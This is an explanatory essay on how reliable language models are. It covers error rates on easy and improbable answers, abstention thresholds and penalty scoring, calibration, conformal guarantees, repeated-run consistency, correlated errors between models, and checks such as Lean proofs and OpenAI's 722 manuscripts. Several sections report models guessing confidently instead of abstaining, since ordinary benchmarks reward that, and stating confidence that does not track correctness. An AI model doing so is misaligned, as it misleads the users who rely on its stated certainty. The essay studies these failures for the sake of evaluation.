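The finding is weaker evidence against the comparison with beginners than it may seem, because people also make errors on easy questions. On the study's scale, adding 24427 and 7120 has a difficulty of about 35, meaning that people expected an average person to get it wrong about 35% of the time. Even the three-letter anagram "efe" has a difficulty of 18. These are estimates from a fitted curve, not measured error rates, but they suggest that people didn't expect beginners to be perfectly reliable on such tasks. To refute the premise that models make fewer errors, a study would have to show that people make fewer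 errors on the easy questions than models do.

Zhou and colleagues also found that newer models in each family abstained less often than early ones and gave wrong answers instead. GPT-4 hardly ever abstained, even on the hardest questions. This pattern no longer holds for all models. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of SimpleQA, and the best models on AA-Omniscience in 2026 give many right answers and few wrong ones.

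It is less clear whether current models have a range of easy questions they answer without errors. The study left out models that use tools or reason at length, which now do much better at arithmetic. In a separate document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which later models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had the same problems. These problems had therefore not disappeared by late 2024, but the examples can't establish how common they were. Showing that errors are rare also takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a model errs on fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions of some kind, a tester needs about 3,000 right answers in a row.

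### Errors when the right answer is unusual

Models also make more errors when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), reasoning that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable as text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

One of their tasks was to decode a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were probable sentences and 13% when they were improbable sequences of words. It reversed 97% of word lists correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when the answer was not.

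Accuracy also depends on how common the task is. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. It was also asked to decode a sentence in which each letter had been shifted by 12 places, which is much rarer on the internet than a shift of 13. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", a fluent sentence with no visible sign of the error.

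These tests used models from before long reasoning became common, so later training might have removed the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of them on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

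The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For example, o1-preview got 100% of acronyms right when it used the first letter of each word and 99.9% when it used the second. But on a harder sorting task, it was still better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse.

This is better evidence than most that next-token training leaves lasting defects, because the researchers predicted a particular defect from the training objective and then found it in a model that had been trained further. But it doesn't show that the defect is permanent. They tested one reasoning model from 2024, and they suggest that adding modules that run Python code, whose output doesn't depend on how likely a text is, might solve the problem.

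An average error rate can hide this effect, which matters when comparing models with beginners. Suppose 95% of a clerk's messages have probable contents and 5% have improbable ones, and a model decodes them with o1-preview's accuracies of 92% and 47%. The model gets about 90% right overall. A careful beginner who gets 85% of both kinds right makes more errors overall, but gets only 15% of the improbable messages wrong, compared with the model's 53%.

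Unusual cases are often the ones that matter most. If a doctor deliberately prescribes an uncommon dose, or a contract clause differs by one word from the standard form, a system that tends towards the usual text will make its errors there. With the numbers above, in every 1,000 messages the model makes about 76 errors on common cases and 27 on unusual ones, while the beginner makes about 143 and 8. The beginner is therefore the better choice if an error on an unusual case does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as an error on a common one.

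### What users believe about a model's accuracy

People need to know roughly what a model's error rate is to use it in deciding whether to rely on the model. Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones after reading the models' explanations. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, people had more confidence in the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, while the models' own confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time.

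Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, so people may trust a long answer more than a short one that is just as likely to be wrong. People responded sensibly when the model said it was unsure. When the researchers simulated a system whose wording matched the model's confidence, both problems shrank. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, probably because people can know an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one.

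These experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. The researchers also told participants not to look up the short answers, and to answer the multiple-choice questions from their own knowledge and the model's response. A person who is free to search can look up the answer when the model expresses doubt.

People may overestimate beginners too, and the study didn't test this. But a supervisor usually knows that a new colleague is new, and can watch their work over the first few weeks. A chatbot's answers are equally fluent whether they are at a beginner's level or an expert's. Someone who trusts a chatbot too much can do worse than someone who is suitably cautious with a less accurate source.

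### A narrower conclusion

The argument still works if expected loss replaces the error rate and both sides of the comparison include the supervision they would actually get. In symbols, a model is the better choice for a task if

Lₘ + Cₘ < Lₚ + Cₚ

where L is the expected loss from the errors that remain after checking, C is the cost of the work and the checking, and the subscripts m and p stand for the model and the inexperienced person. If this holds, the fact that the model sometimes errs is no reason to prefer the person, who errs too. An employer may still prefer to train the person for other reasons, such as needing experienced staff later.

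The argument that models already beat inexperienced people is strongest for short factual questions outside a person's own field, when the alternative is an unaided guess. Even older models did well on such questions, and laypeople who overruled them did slightly worse than the models. The argument is weaker for a well-supervised trainee's office job, especially if the work includes rare cases where an unnoticed error is expensive. An employer could test the model on such a job by giving it and the trainees the same past cases, including unusual ones, and running the model several times on each. The employer should record how many errors each makes, how large they are, and how many the supervisor catches.

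A model that passes this test is reliable only in sense 3, and the stated bound is the beginner's performance. If trainees enter 8% of invoices incorrectly, a model can beat them and still get 5% wrong.

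## How probable an answer must be before it is trusted

An employer choosing between a model and a trainee compares expected losses over a whole job. Someone with a single answer decides only whether to use it. Using it is better than abstaining if its probability of being right is above a confidence threshold, which also comes from comparing expected losses.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a right answer gains G, a wrong one loses L, and abstaining gains and loses nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being right, using it gains pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when

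p > L / (G + L)

The gains and losses below are invented.

| Situation | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia question, no deduction | 1 point | 0 | 0% |
| Trivia question, one-point deduction | 1 point | 1 point | 50% |
| Drug dose | $5 | $50,000 | 99.99% |

In the last row, a nurse asks a model for a dose. A right answer saves $5 worth of time, and a wrong one does $50,000 of harm on average. The nurse should use the answer only if it is more than 99.99% likely to be right, and otherwise look the dose up.

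Abstaining is harmless here because the nurse can look the dose up. If abstaining costs A, the threshold falls to (L − A)/(G + L). In an emergency with no reference book at hand, where doing nothing costs $10,000 on average, the nurse should act on an answer that is more than 80% likely to be right.

Wrong answers also differ in how much harm they do, so L is an average over the mistakes the model might plausibly make. If the plausible answers are 5 mg and 5.5 mg, the model's answer can be trusted at a lower probability than if they are 5 mg and 50 mg. Kalai and colleagues note that overstating a lift's capacity on its sign is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student study.

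Here p is the probability that a particular answer is correct, which can differ from the model's overall accuracy. A model might get 99.99% of all doses right but only 90% of those for a rarely prescribed drug, and a nurse asking about that drug should use 90% as p.

### Penalties that match a threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests of language models that is the same formula with G = 1. A test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer, with L = t/(1 − t), so that answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above a threshold t. Putting this L into L/(1 + L) gives t.

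The penalties are 1, 3 and 9 for thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues gave the penalty for 75% as 2, which actually corresponds to a threshold of 67%. The Nature article uses 3.

Equivalently, the test can give 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t converts these to the other scores, which are 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues find this version easier to understand, since someone who gets 75% credit for abstaining should obviously guess only when more than 75% sure.

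Penalizing wrong answers is an old practice in exams. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams have used it, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. AA-Omniscience's main score is right answers minus wrong ones, so the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%, meaning that answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

The choice of penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. The table applies each penalty to the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues reported. Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong, and o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong.

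| Threshold | Penalty | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 50% | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 75% | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 90% | 9 | −212 | −651 |

o4-mini leads only if a wrong answer costs less than about 4% of what a right one gains. For almost any real use, the cautious model is better. But a program that always abstained would score 0 and beat both models at every penalty from 1 upwards. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since nobody had told them about a penalty.

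### What models do when told the penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested whether models adjust when the question states how the test scores errors. They call such questions "open rubric" and ordinary ones, which don't state the scoring, "closed rubric".

On ordinary SimpleQA questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. With instructions that only right answers counted and that the models should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had therefore ranked lower on accuracy because it was abstaining, not because it knew less.

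The same figures show how well GPT-5-mini chose when to abstain. When its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5% of questions, the share it answered correctly rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it was already giving. This is better evidence that a model can identify questions it is likely to get wrong than a comparison between two different models.

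The larger experiment tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. (The code's instructions, *Reproducing the experiments*, list the OpenAI model as GPT-5.2.) Each model answered the questions with no stated rule and then with thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. With one exception, the models abstained more often as the threshold rose.

The next table gives the average score per question at a penalty of 1. In the last column, the model also abstained if it gave two inconsistent answers.

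| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, and comparing two answers helped further. But when no rule was stated, comparing answers lowered every model's accuracy, and Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that makes the models more trustworthy.

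At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero when they answered only once, even though the instructions stated the rule. A score below zero means fewer than 75% of the answers given were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models became more cautious as the penalty rose, but not cautious enough. SimpleQA is a hard set of questions for models without search, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary questions.

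Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks about a drug dose doesn't add that a mistake would do 10,000 times as much harm as a right answer would do good, so the model has to infer the stakes. Dividing responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions also leaves out useful hedged replies, such as "I would guess 1912, but check".

### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

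A threshold is useful only if the probability compared with it is roughly correct. If a model assigns a probability of 99.99% to its answers about a dose but only 97% of them are right, the nurse who follows the formula will make 300 times as many mistakes as expected.

The probability also has to be generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers call this discrimination, and measure it by how often the right answer gets the higher probability in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, as Steyvers and colleagues did. If a model states 80% confidence in every answer, any threshold accepts either all of its answers or none, even if the model is well calibrated.

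Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on GAIA, which requires web browsing and handling files, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones.

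On open-ended tasks like GAIA's, a recent agent's average confidence may roughly match its accuracy while its confidence in a particular answer does little to predict whether that answer is right. This limits how useful a confidence threshold is, because raising it rejects right answers along with wrong ones.

Mistakes in a test can also make a model look overconfident. An earlier study had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks. An agent that confidently solves such a task appears overconfident if its correct answer is marked wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the 26 sound tasks, where measured calibration was noticeably better than on the full set.

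In mid-2025, language models were still poorly calibrated on hard questions. Kalai and colleagues report that most had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions on which none scored above 30%. A model that always claimed 95% confidence and answered 20% of questions correctly would have an error of 75%.

### What post-training does to calibration

Post-training doesn't necessarily ruin calibration, although GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse with reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues write that models trained to avoid false statements should be poorly calibrated, but by "calibrated" they mean that a model's output matches the statistics of its training text. A model can depart from those statistics, for example by abstaining more often than people do, and still state confidence that matches its accuracy.

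The effect of post-training on stated confidence should depend on what the training rewards. Rewarding only right answers does not encourage the model to report doubt. Rewarding a low Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues use as their overall measure of predictability, does. The score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives a worse one of 0.30.

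| Stated confidence | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

Stating a probability honestly gives the lowest error, whatever the probability is. Rabanser and colleagues think the recent improvement in calibration suggests that developers have deliberately trained for it, but the study's measurements can't confirm this.

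A model can be well calibrated even if it has learned little. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

### Confidence in the middle of an argument

Developers want to use a model's confidence while it is still reasoning, so that software can stop it at a doubtful step. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested whether stated confidence drops when a model makes a mistake. Four open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4) made 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems. After each step, they stated their confidence in that step and in the solution so far.

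Theron kept the problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step in each faulty solution. In a check against 100 solutions with known errors, Opus found the exact step in 85. This left 2,017 faulty solutions.

At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. It fell by 10 points or more in 8.7% of Llama's errors and in at most 1.6% of the other models' errors. Theron compared sound steps with steps at or after an error, at the same position in a solution. The sound step had the higher confidence only 50% to 56% of the time, which is close to chance, so no confidence threshold would have been of much use.

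The models did respond when Theron changed their stated confidence. After a wrong step, they corrected themselves 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often when the inserted confidence was 10% than when it was 95%. But inserting 10% after a correct step made models abandon sound reasoning, and the share of problems they solved fell by up to 22.8 points. Lowering the stated confidence therefore helps only if something else has located the error.

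These models are small, and none had the long reinforcement training in which reasoning models learn to backtrack, so the result may not apply to the leading systems of 2026. It also covers only mathematics, and only the confidence that models state as a percentage. Confidence can also be measured by how often a model repeats the same answer, and on SimpleQA this was a better guide to accuracy than the confidence the model stated.

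### Conformal methods

Conformal methods set a threshold without assuming that a model's confidence is calibrated. They use questions with known answers, called the calibration set, to measure how the model's confidence scores relate to its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on conformal abstention by Abbasi Yadkori and others as similar to their own method of comparing answers.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to give a wrong answer to at most 5% of questions and lets it abstain when its confidence is too low. The hospital collects 999 questions with known answers and records the model's answer and confidence for each. It then finds the lowest confidence threshold at which the model would have given at most 49 wrong answers, and uses that threshold for the next question.

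The proof treats the next question as the thousandth member of the set. If the 999 questions produce at most 49 wrong answers, all 1,000 can produce at most 50. If the questions come in random order, any of the 1,000 was equally likely to be the last, so the chance that the last one gets a wrong answer is at most 50 in 1,000, or 5%. (Strictly, the proof uses the lowest threshold that allows at most 50 wrong answers among all 1,000. The hospital's threshold is never below it.)

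The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are uninformative, but the model then has to abstain far more often than it would with better scores. If a model is wrong on 40% of questions and its confidence scores are random, it can answer only about one question in eight under the guarantee.

However, the 5% is an average over all questions. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 questions are about common drugs and 100 are about rare ones.

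| Questions | Number | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common drugs | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Rare drugs | 100 | 41 | 41% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

Although the guarantee holds, a doctor who specialises in a rare disease receives wrong answers 41% of the time. The hospital could calibrate separately for rare drugs, but it would need enough questions about them with known answers, and the same problem could return within that group. Ruling the problem out entirely would require a calibration set for each question, which would mean already knowing the answer.

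The 5% is also a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. If the model answers only 100 of the 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, it meets the guarantee even though half of its answers are false. A nurse deciding whether to use an answer needs to know the error rate among the answers given, and a conformal guarantee limits that rate only if its designers choose it as the target.

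### How many trials a low error rate takes

A hospital might instead test the whole system and accept it if the error rate is low enough. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% after about 3/r trials, so a hospital that sees no errors in that many trials can be 95% confident that the rate is below r.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors |
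|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The drug dose in the first example had a threshold of 99.99%, so the last row applies to it. Each trial also needs a verified answer. The two postgraduates who checked long answers for the HalluHard study took about an hour per answer, so even the 2,995 trials in the second row would take them about 3,000 hours. Short answers are much quicker to check against an answer key.

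Showing that an error rate is below 1% takes 299 trials if the tester allows no errors, 473 if the tester allows one, and 628 if the tester allows two. A model needs a true error rate well below 1% to have a good chance of passing. At 0.5%, it would get through 299 trials without an error only 22% of the time.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of reliability when a developer has tested several versions of a model. Suppose a developer tests ten versions, each with a true error rate of 1%, and releases the first one that gets through 299 trials without an error. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To correct for this, the developer would have to set the number of versions in advance and require more trials of each.

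For the most dangerous systems, such tests would take too long. Showing that a system meets the American aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single machine. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level because they require impractical amounts of testing, and that models that predict how reliability grows as programmers fix faults don't remove the need for that testing.

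Running several separately written programs and comparing their outputs doesn't avoid the problem either, according to Butler and Finelli. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and fail independently, they fail together once in 100 million runs. But confirming that figure by testing would take about 300 million runs, so the engineer has to assume independence rather than measure it.

Littlewood found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level, but recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

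Safety engineers therefore also rely on evidence about how a system works and how it can fail. Rabanser and colleagues give examples from aviation and nuclear power. The US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to behave the same way whenever it receives the same input, and requires sensors to be tested in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. The nuclear regulator models thousands of possible failures in a reactor. This approach is hard to apply to language models because their behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers and nobody can yet list the ways they might fail.

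A language model may still meet a modest reliability bound. A few hundred trials can support a claim of 99% reliability on a well-defined task, and a few thousand can support 99.9%.

### Why a test result stops applying

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same source as the questions people will ask. A hospital that tests a model on 299 questions about antibiotics learns little about the model's answers on chemotherapy. If the 299 questions are rewordings of ten originals, the hospital has far fewer than 299 independent trials.

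Rewording a request can change the result. Rabanser and colleagues had each agent carry out tasks under five rewordings with the same meaning, along the lines of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Many models did worse on the rewordings, although the latest ones were modestly better than their predecessors. Most agents still performed well when the researchers made tools fail 20% of the time or changed the names and formats of data. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that real technical faults did less damage than superficial changes in wording.

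The definition of reliability in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) requires a model to work accurately, consistently and robustly even when the inputs differ from those it was trained on. A test on a fixed set of questions measures only accuracy.

A change to the model is a more basic problem, because the new version may fail on questions that the old one got right, even if it is better on average. The earlier trials therefore don't count towards the new total. If the provider updates the model every month, a hospital that wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 new trials each month, or has to argue that the update couldn't have affected its task. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time even when the agent stays the same, because databases, tools and the outside world also change.

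### Succeeding every time

Even on a fixed task with a fixed model, an average success rate doesn't show how often repeated attempts all succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each run and the runs are independent, it has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. To have a 90% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, it would need a 98.7% chance on each run.

The 43% applies only if every task has the same 90% chance. The three agents below all succeed on 90% of runs on average.

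| Agent | Average success | At least one of eight runs | All eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Certain on half the tasks, 80% chance on the rest | 90% | almost 100% | 58% |
| Certain on nine tasks in ten, hopeless on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Someone who can check whether an answer is right, such as a programmer with a good set of tests, may prefer the first agent and run it until it succeeds. A company that answers the same customer request thousands of times would probably prefer the third agent and pass the tenth kind of task to a person.

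Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times to measure this. Outcome consistency, which is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, was low to modest in all the models, and even the newest ones did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The amount of computation they used varied widely.

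Some of this variation remains even when tokens aren't chosen at random. Where they could, Rabanser and colleagues set the models to pick the most probable token every time. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on what else the provider's computers are processing, can still change which token is picked when two are almost equally probable. The rest of the run then proceeds differently.

Running each task only five times makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a true consistency score of 0.64, but with five runs the measured score averages 0.71. The researchers also used only one set-up for each benchmark, and τ-bench supplied only 26 tasks. So the finding that consistency is low is better supported than any ranking of particular models.

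Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because a larger model can approach a task in more ways. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't imply accuracy. Over the 24 months of releases in the study, accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

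How much this matters depends on who acts on the result. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. The threshold formula leads to the same conclusion. If a wrong result loses 99 times what a right one gains, an agent acting alone needs to be 99% likely to be right. If a reviewer catches nine in ten of its errors before they do harm, the average loss from an error falls to 9.9 times the gain and the threshold to about 91%, not counting the resources spent on review.

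## Checking answers from outside the model

An outside check can make an error-prone model safe to use, but only if it catches the errors the model tends to make. Even a careful checker adds little if it tends to miss those same errors.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers wrong and a checker misses 10% of wrong answers. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the causes of the model's errors, 0.5% of all answers are wrong and still pass. But if 40% of the model's errors come from a false claim that the checker also accepts, the checker passes all of those errors and misses 10% of the rest. The share of all answers that are wrong and still pass is then 5% × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 2.3%.

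| Share of errors the checker always accepts | It misses 10% of the rest | It misses 1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.95% | 0.55% |
| 40% | 2.3% | 2.0% |

Making a checker ten times as careful cuts the errors it lets through to a tenth if it shares none of the model's errors, but makes almost no difference if it shares 40% of them.

Voting also depends on the models making independent errors. If three models each get 5% of answers wrong independently, at least two are wrong on 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ of the questions, or about 0.7%. The majority is wrong at most that often, because two wrong answers may differ. If 40% of each model's errors are on questions where all three give the same wrong answer, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.0% to 2.3% of questions. Adding more models with the same weakness cannot bring that below 2%.

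Checkers also reject some right answers. If the checker in the first example rejects 5% of right answers, then out of 1,000 answers it flags 45 wrong ones and about 48 right ones. Just over half of the flags are false alarms, so the people who review them may stop taking them seriously.

### How much different models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It used two public collections of results, one with 71 models and one with 349.

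| Collection | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helm, 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace, 349 models | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. But the errors of more accurate models were also more similar, even when the models came from different companies. A buyer who picks the two best models from different companies may therefore get answers that are less independent than expected.

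The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of the first model's errors that a second model would miss. If the second model is wrong on half of the first model's errors and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 30% of them overall.

Part of the agreement may also come from the questions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would agree more often than if they chose at random. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong, which could explain some of the extra agreement between accurate models. Open questions allow more possible wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different false birthdays for Adam Kalai, and comparing any two would have shown that it was guessing.

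Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' rankings had been independent. The rankings were clearly not independent, but shared error needn't explain the whole difference, because some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable.

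### Calculators and running code

A calculator is close to an ideal check on a model's arithmetic because it doesn't make the same arithmetic errors, but it can't be used to check whether the model chose the right numbers.

Running a program is a weak check on its quality. Of the 12 programs in Perrett and colleagues' test that did clearly worse than the experts' programs, only three failed to run. A rule that rejected implausibly large effects would probably have caught four more. The other five might well have passed both checks.

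Tests with known answers catch more, but only for the cases they include. They are also not an independent check if the model writes them. Suppose a manager asks for a program that deletes the accounts of customers who have been inactive for a year. The manager means 12 months, but the model writes the program to use a calendar year. The model's tests will contain the same mistake, so the program will pass them all.

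### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, barring a fault in the checker. A persuasive style or a famous author doesn't affect the result. No other check in common use is nearly as reliable for confirming that a formal statement has a valid proof.

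The formal statement may still differ from the one the mathematician had in mind. For example, Lean's main mathematical library defines division by zero as zero, so 1/0 = 0 is a theorem there. Someone who formalises a claim about fractions and forgets to exclude zero denominators may prove something slightly different from what a reader would assume. A formal proof can also take a known theorem as given, and Lean then checks only the step from that theorem to the new result. Users can also leave a step unproved with the keyword "sorry", so a careful reader looks for that keyword and for added axioms.

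A valid Lean proof does not show that the written proof it was meant to translate is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a false proof and asked it to turn the proof into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof rested on the claims that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative. But at x = 0 the product is −1, while the original expression is 1. Astra returned a Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the computer accepted it.

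They found a similar gap in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a paper with a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's proof, not that the proof is wrong.

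According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the check is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse an estimate from the paper can't rely on the check in the same way.

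Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in general, translating mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is harder than the halting problem. Like the diagonal proofs, this is a worst-case result, so it doesn't make any particular translation doubtful. People can compare the two texts, and better tools could help them. *Unit* (2026), which presents a proof-checking program, suggests giving each notion and step in the written proof a matching named item in the formal one, but adds that even this would not establish that the two correspond.

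### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The Lean proof checker covered only part of OpenAI's next release. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

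A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some and only updating a citation in one. The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this is not an error rate, because one day is too short to find every mistake in 722 papers.

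Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae also quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

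The obvious remedy is to publish only verified results. Alex Townsend of Cornell, quoted in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have been a form of abstention, producing fewer results but also fewer false ones. However, Lean does not test whether a result is important. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the number theory manuscripts and found seven notable, only one of which had a Lean proof.

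### Retrieved sources

Most answers can't be formally proved, so the best available check is often to look for a source. This catches almost all invented references, because a catalogue shows whether a paper exists. It is much worse at catching false descriptions of real papers, which made up most of the remaining failures when Fan and colleagues let models search.

A source helps only if it contains the missing information. Majumdar's examples of tasks with missing information include medical diagnosis, which may require another blood test, and programming from an ambiguous specification, which may require the customer's answer to a question. A search engine can supply neither. A source can also be out of date or wrong, and an answer based on a faulty page will pass a check against that page.

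### A second model

A second model can check things that no calculator or catalogue can, such as whether a summary leaves out the main point, but it can also make the same mistakes as the first. When Kim and colleagues used language models to grade other models, each grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer itself. Each grader therefore overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it could not recognise right answers to questions it would have got wrong.

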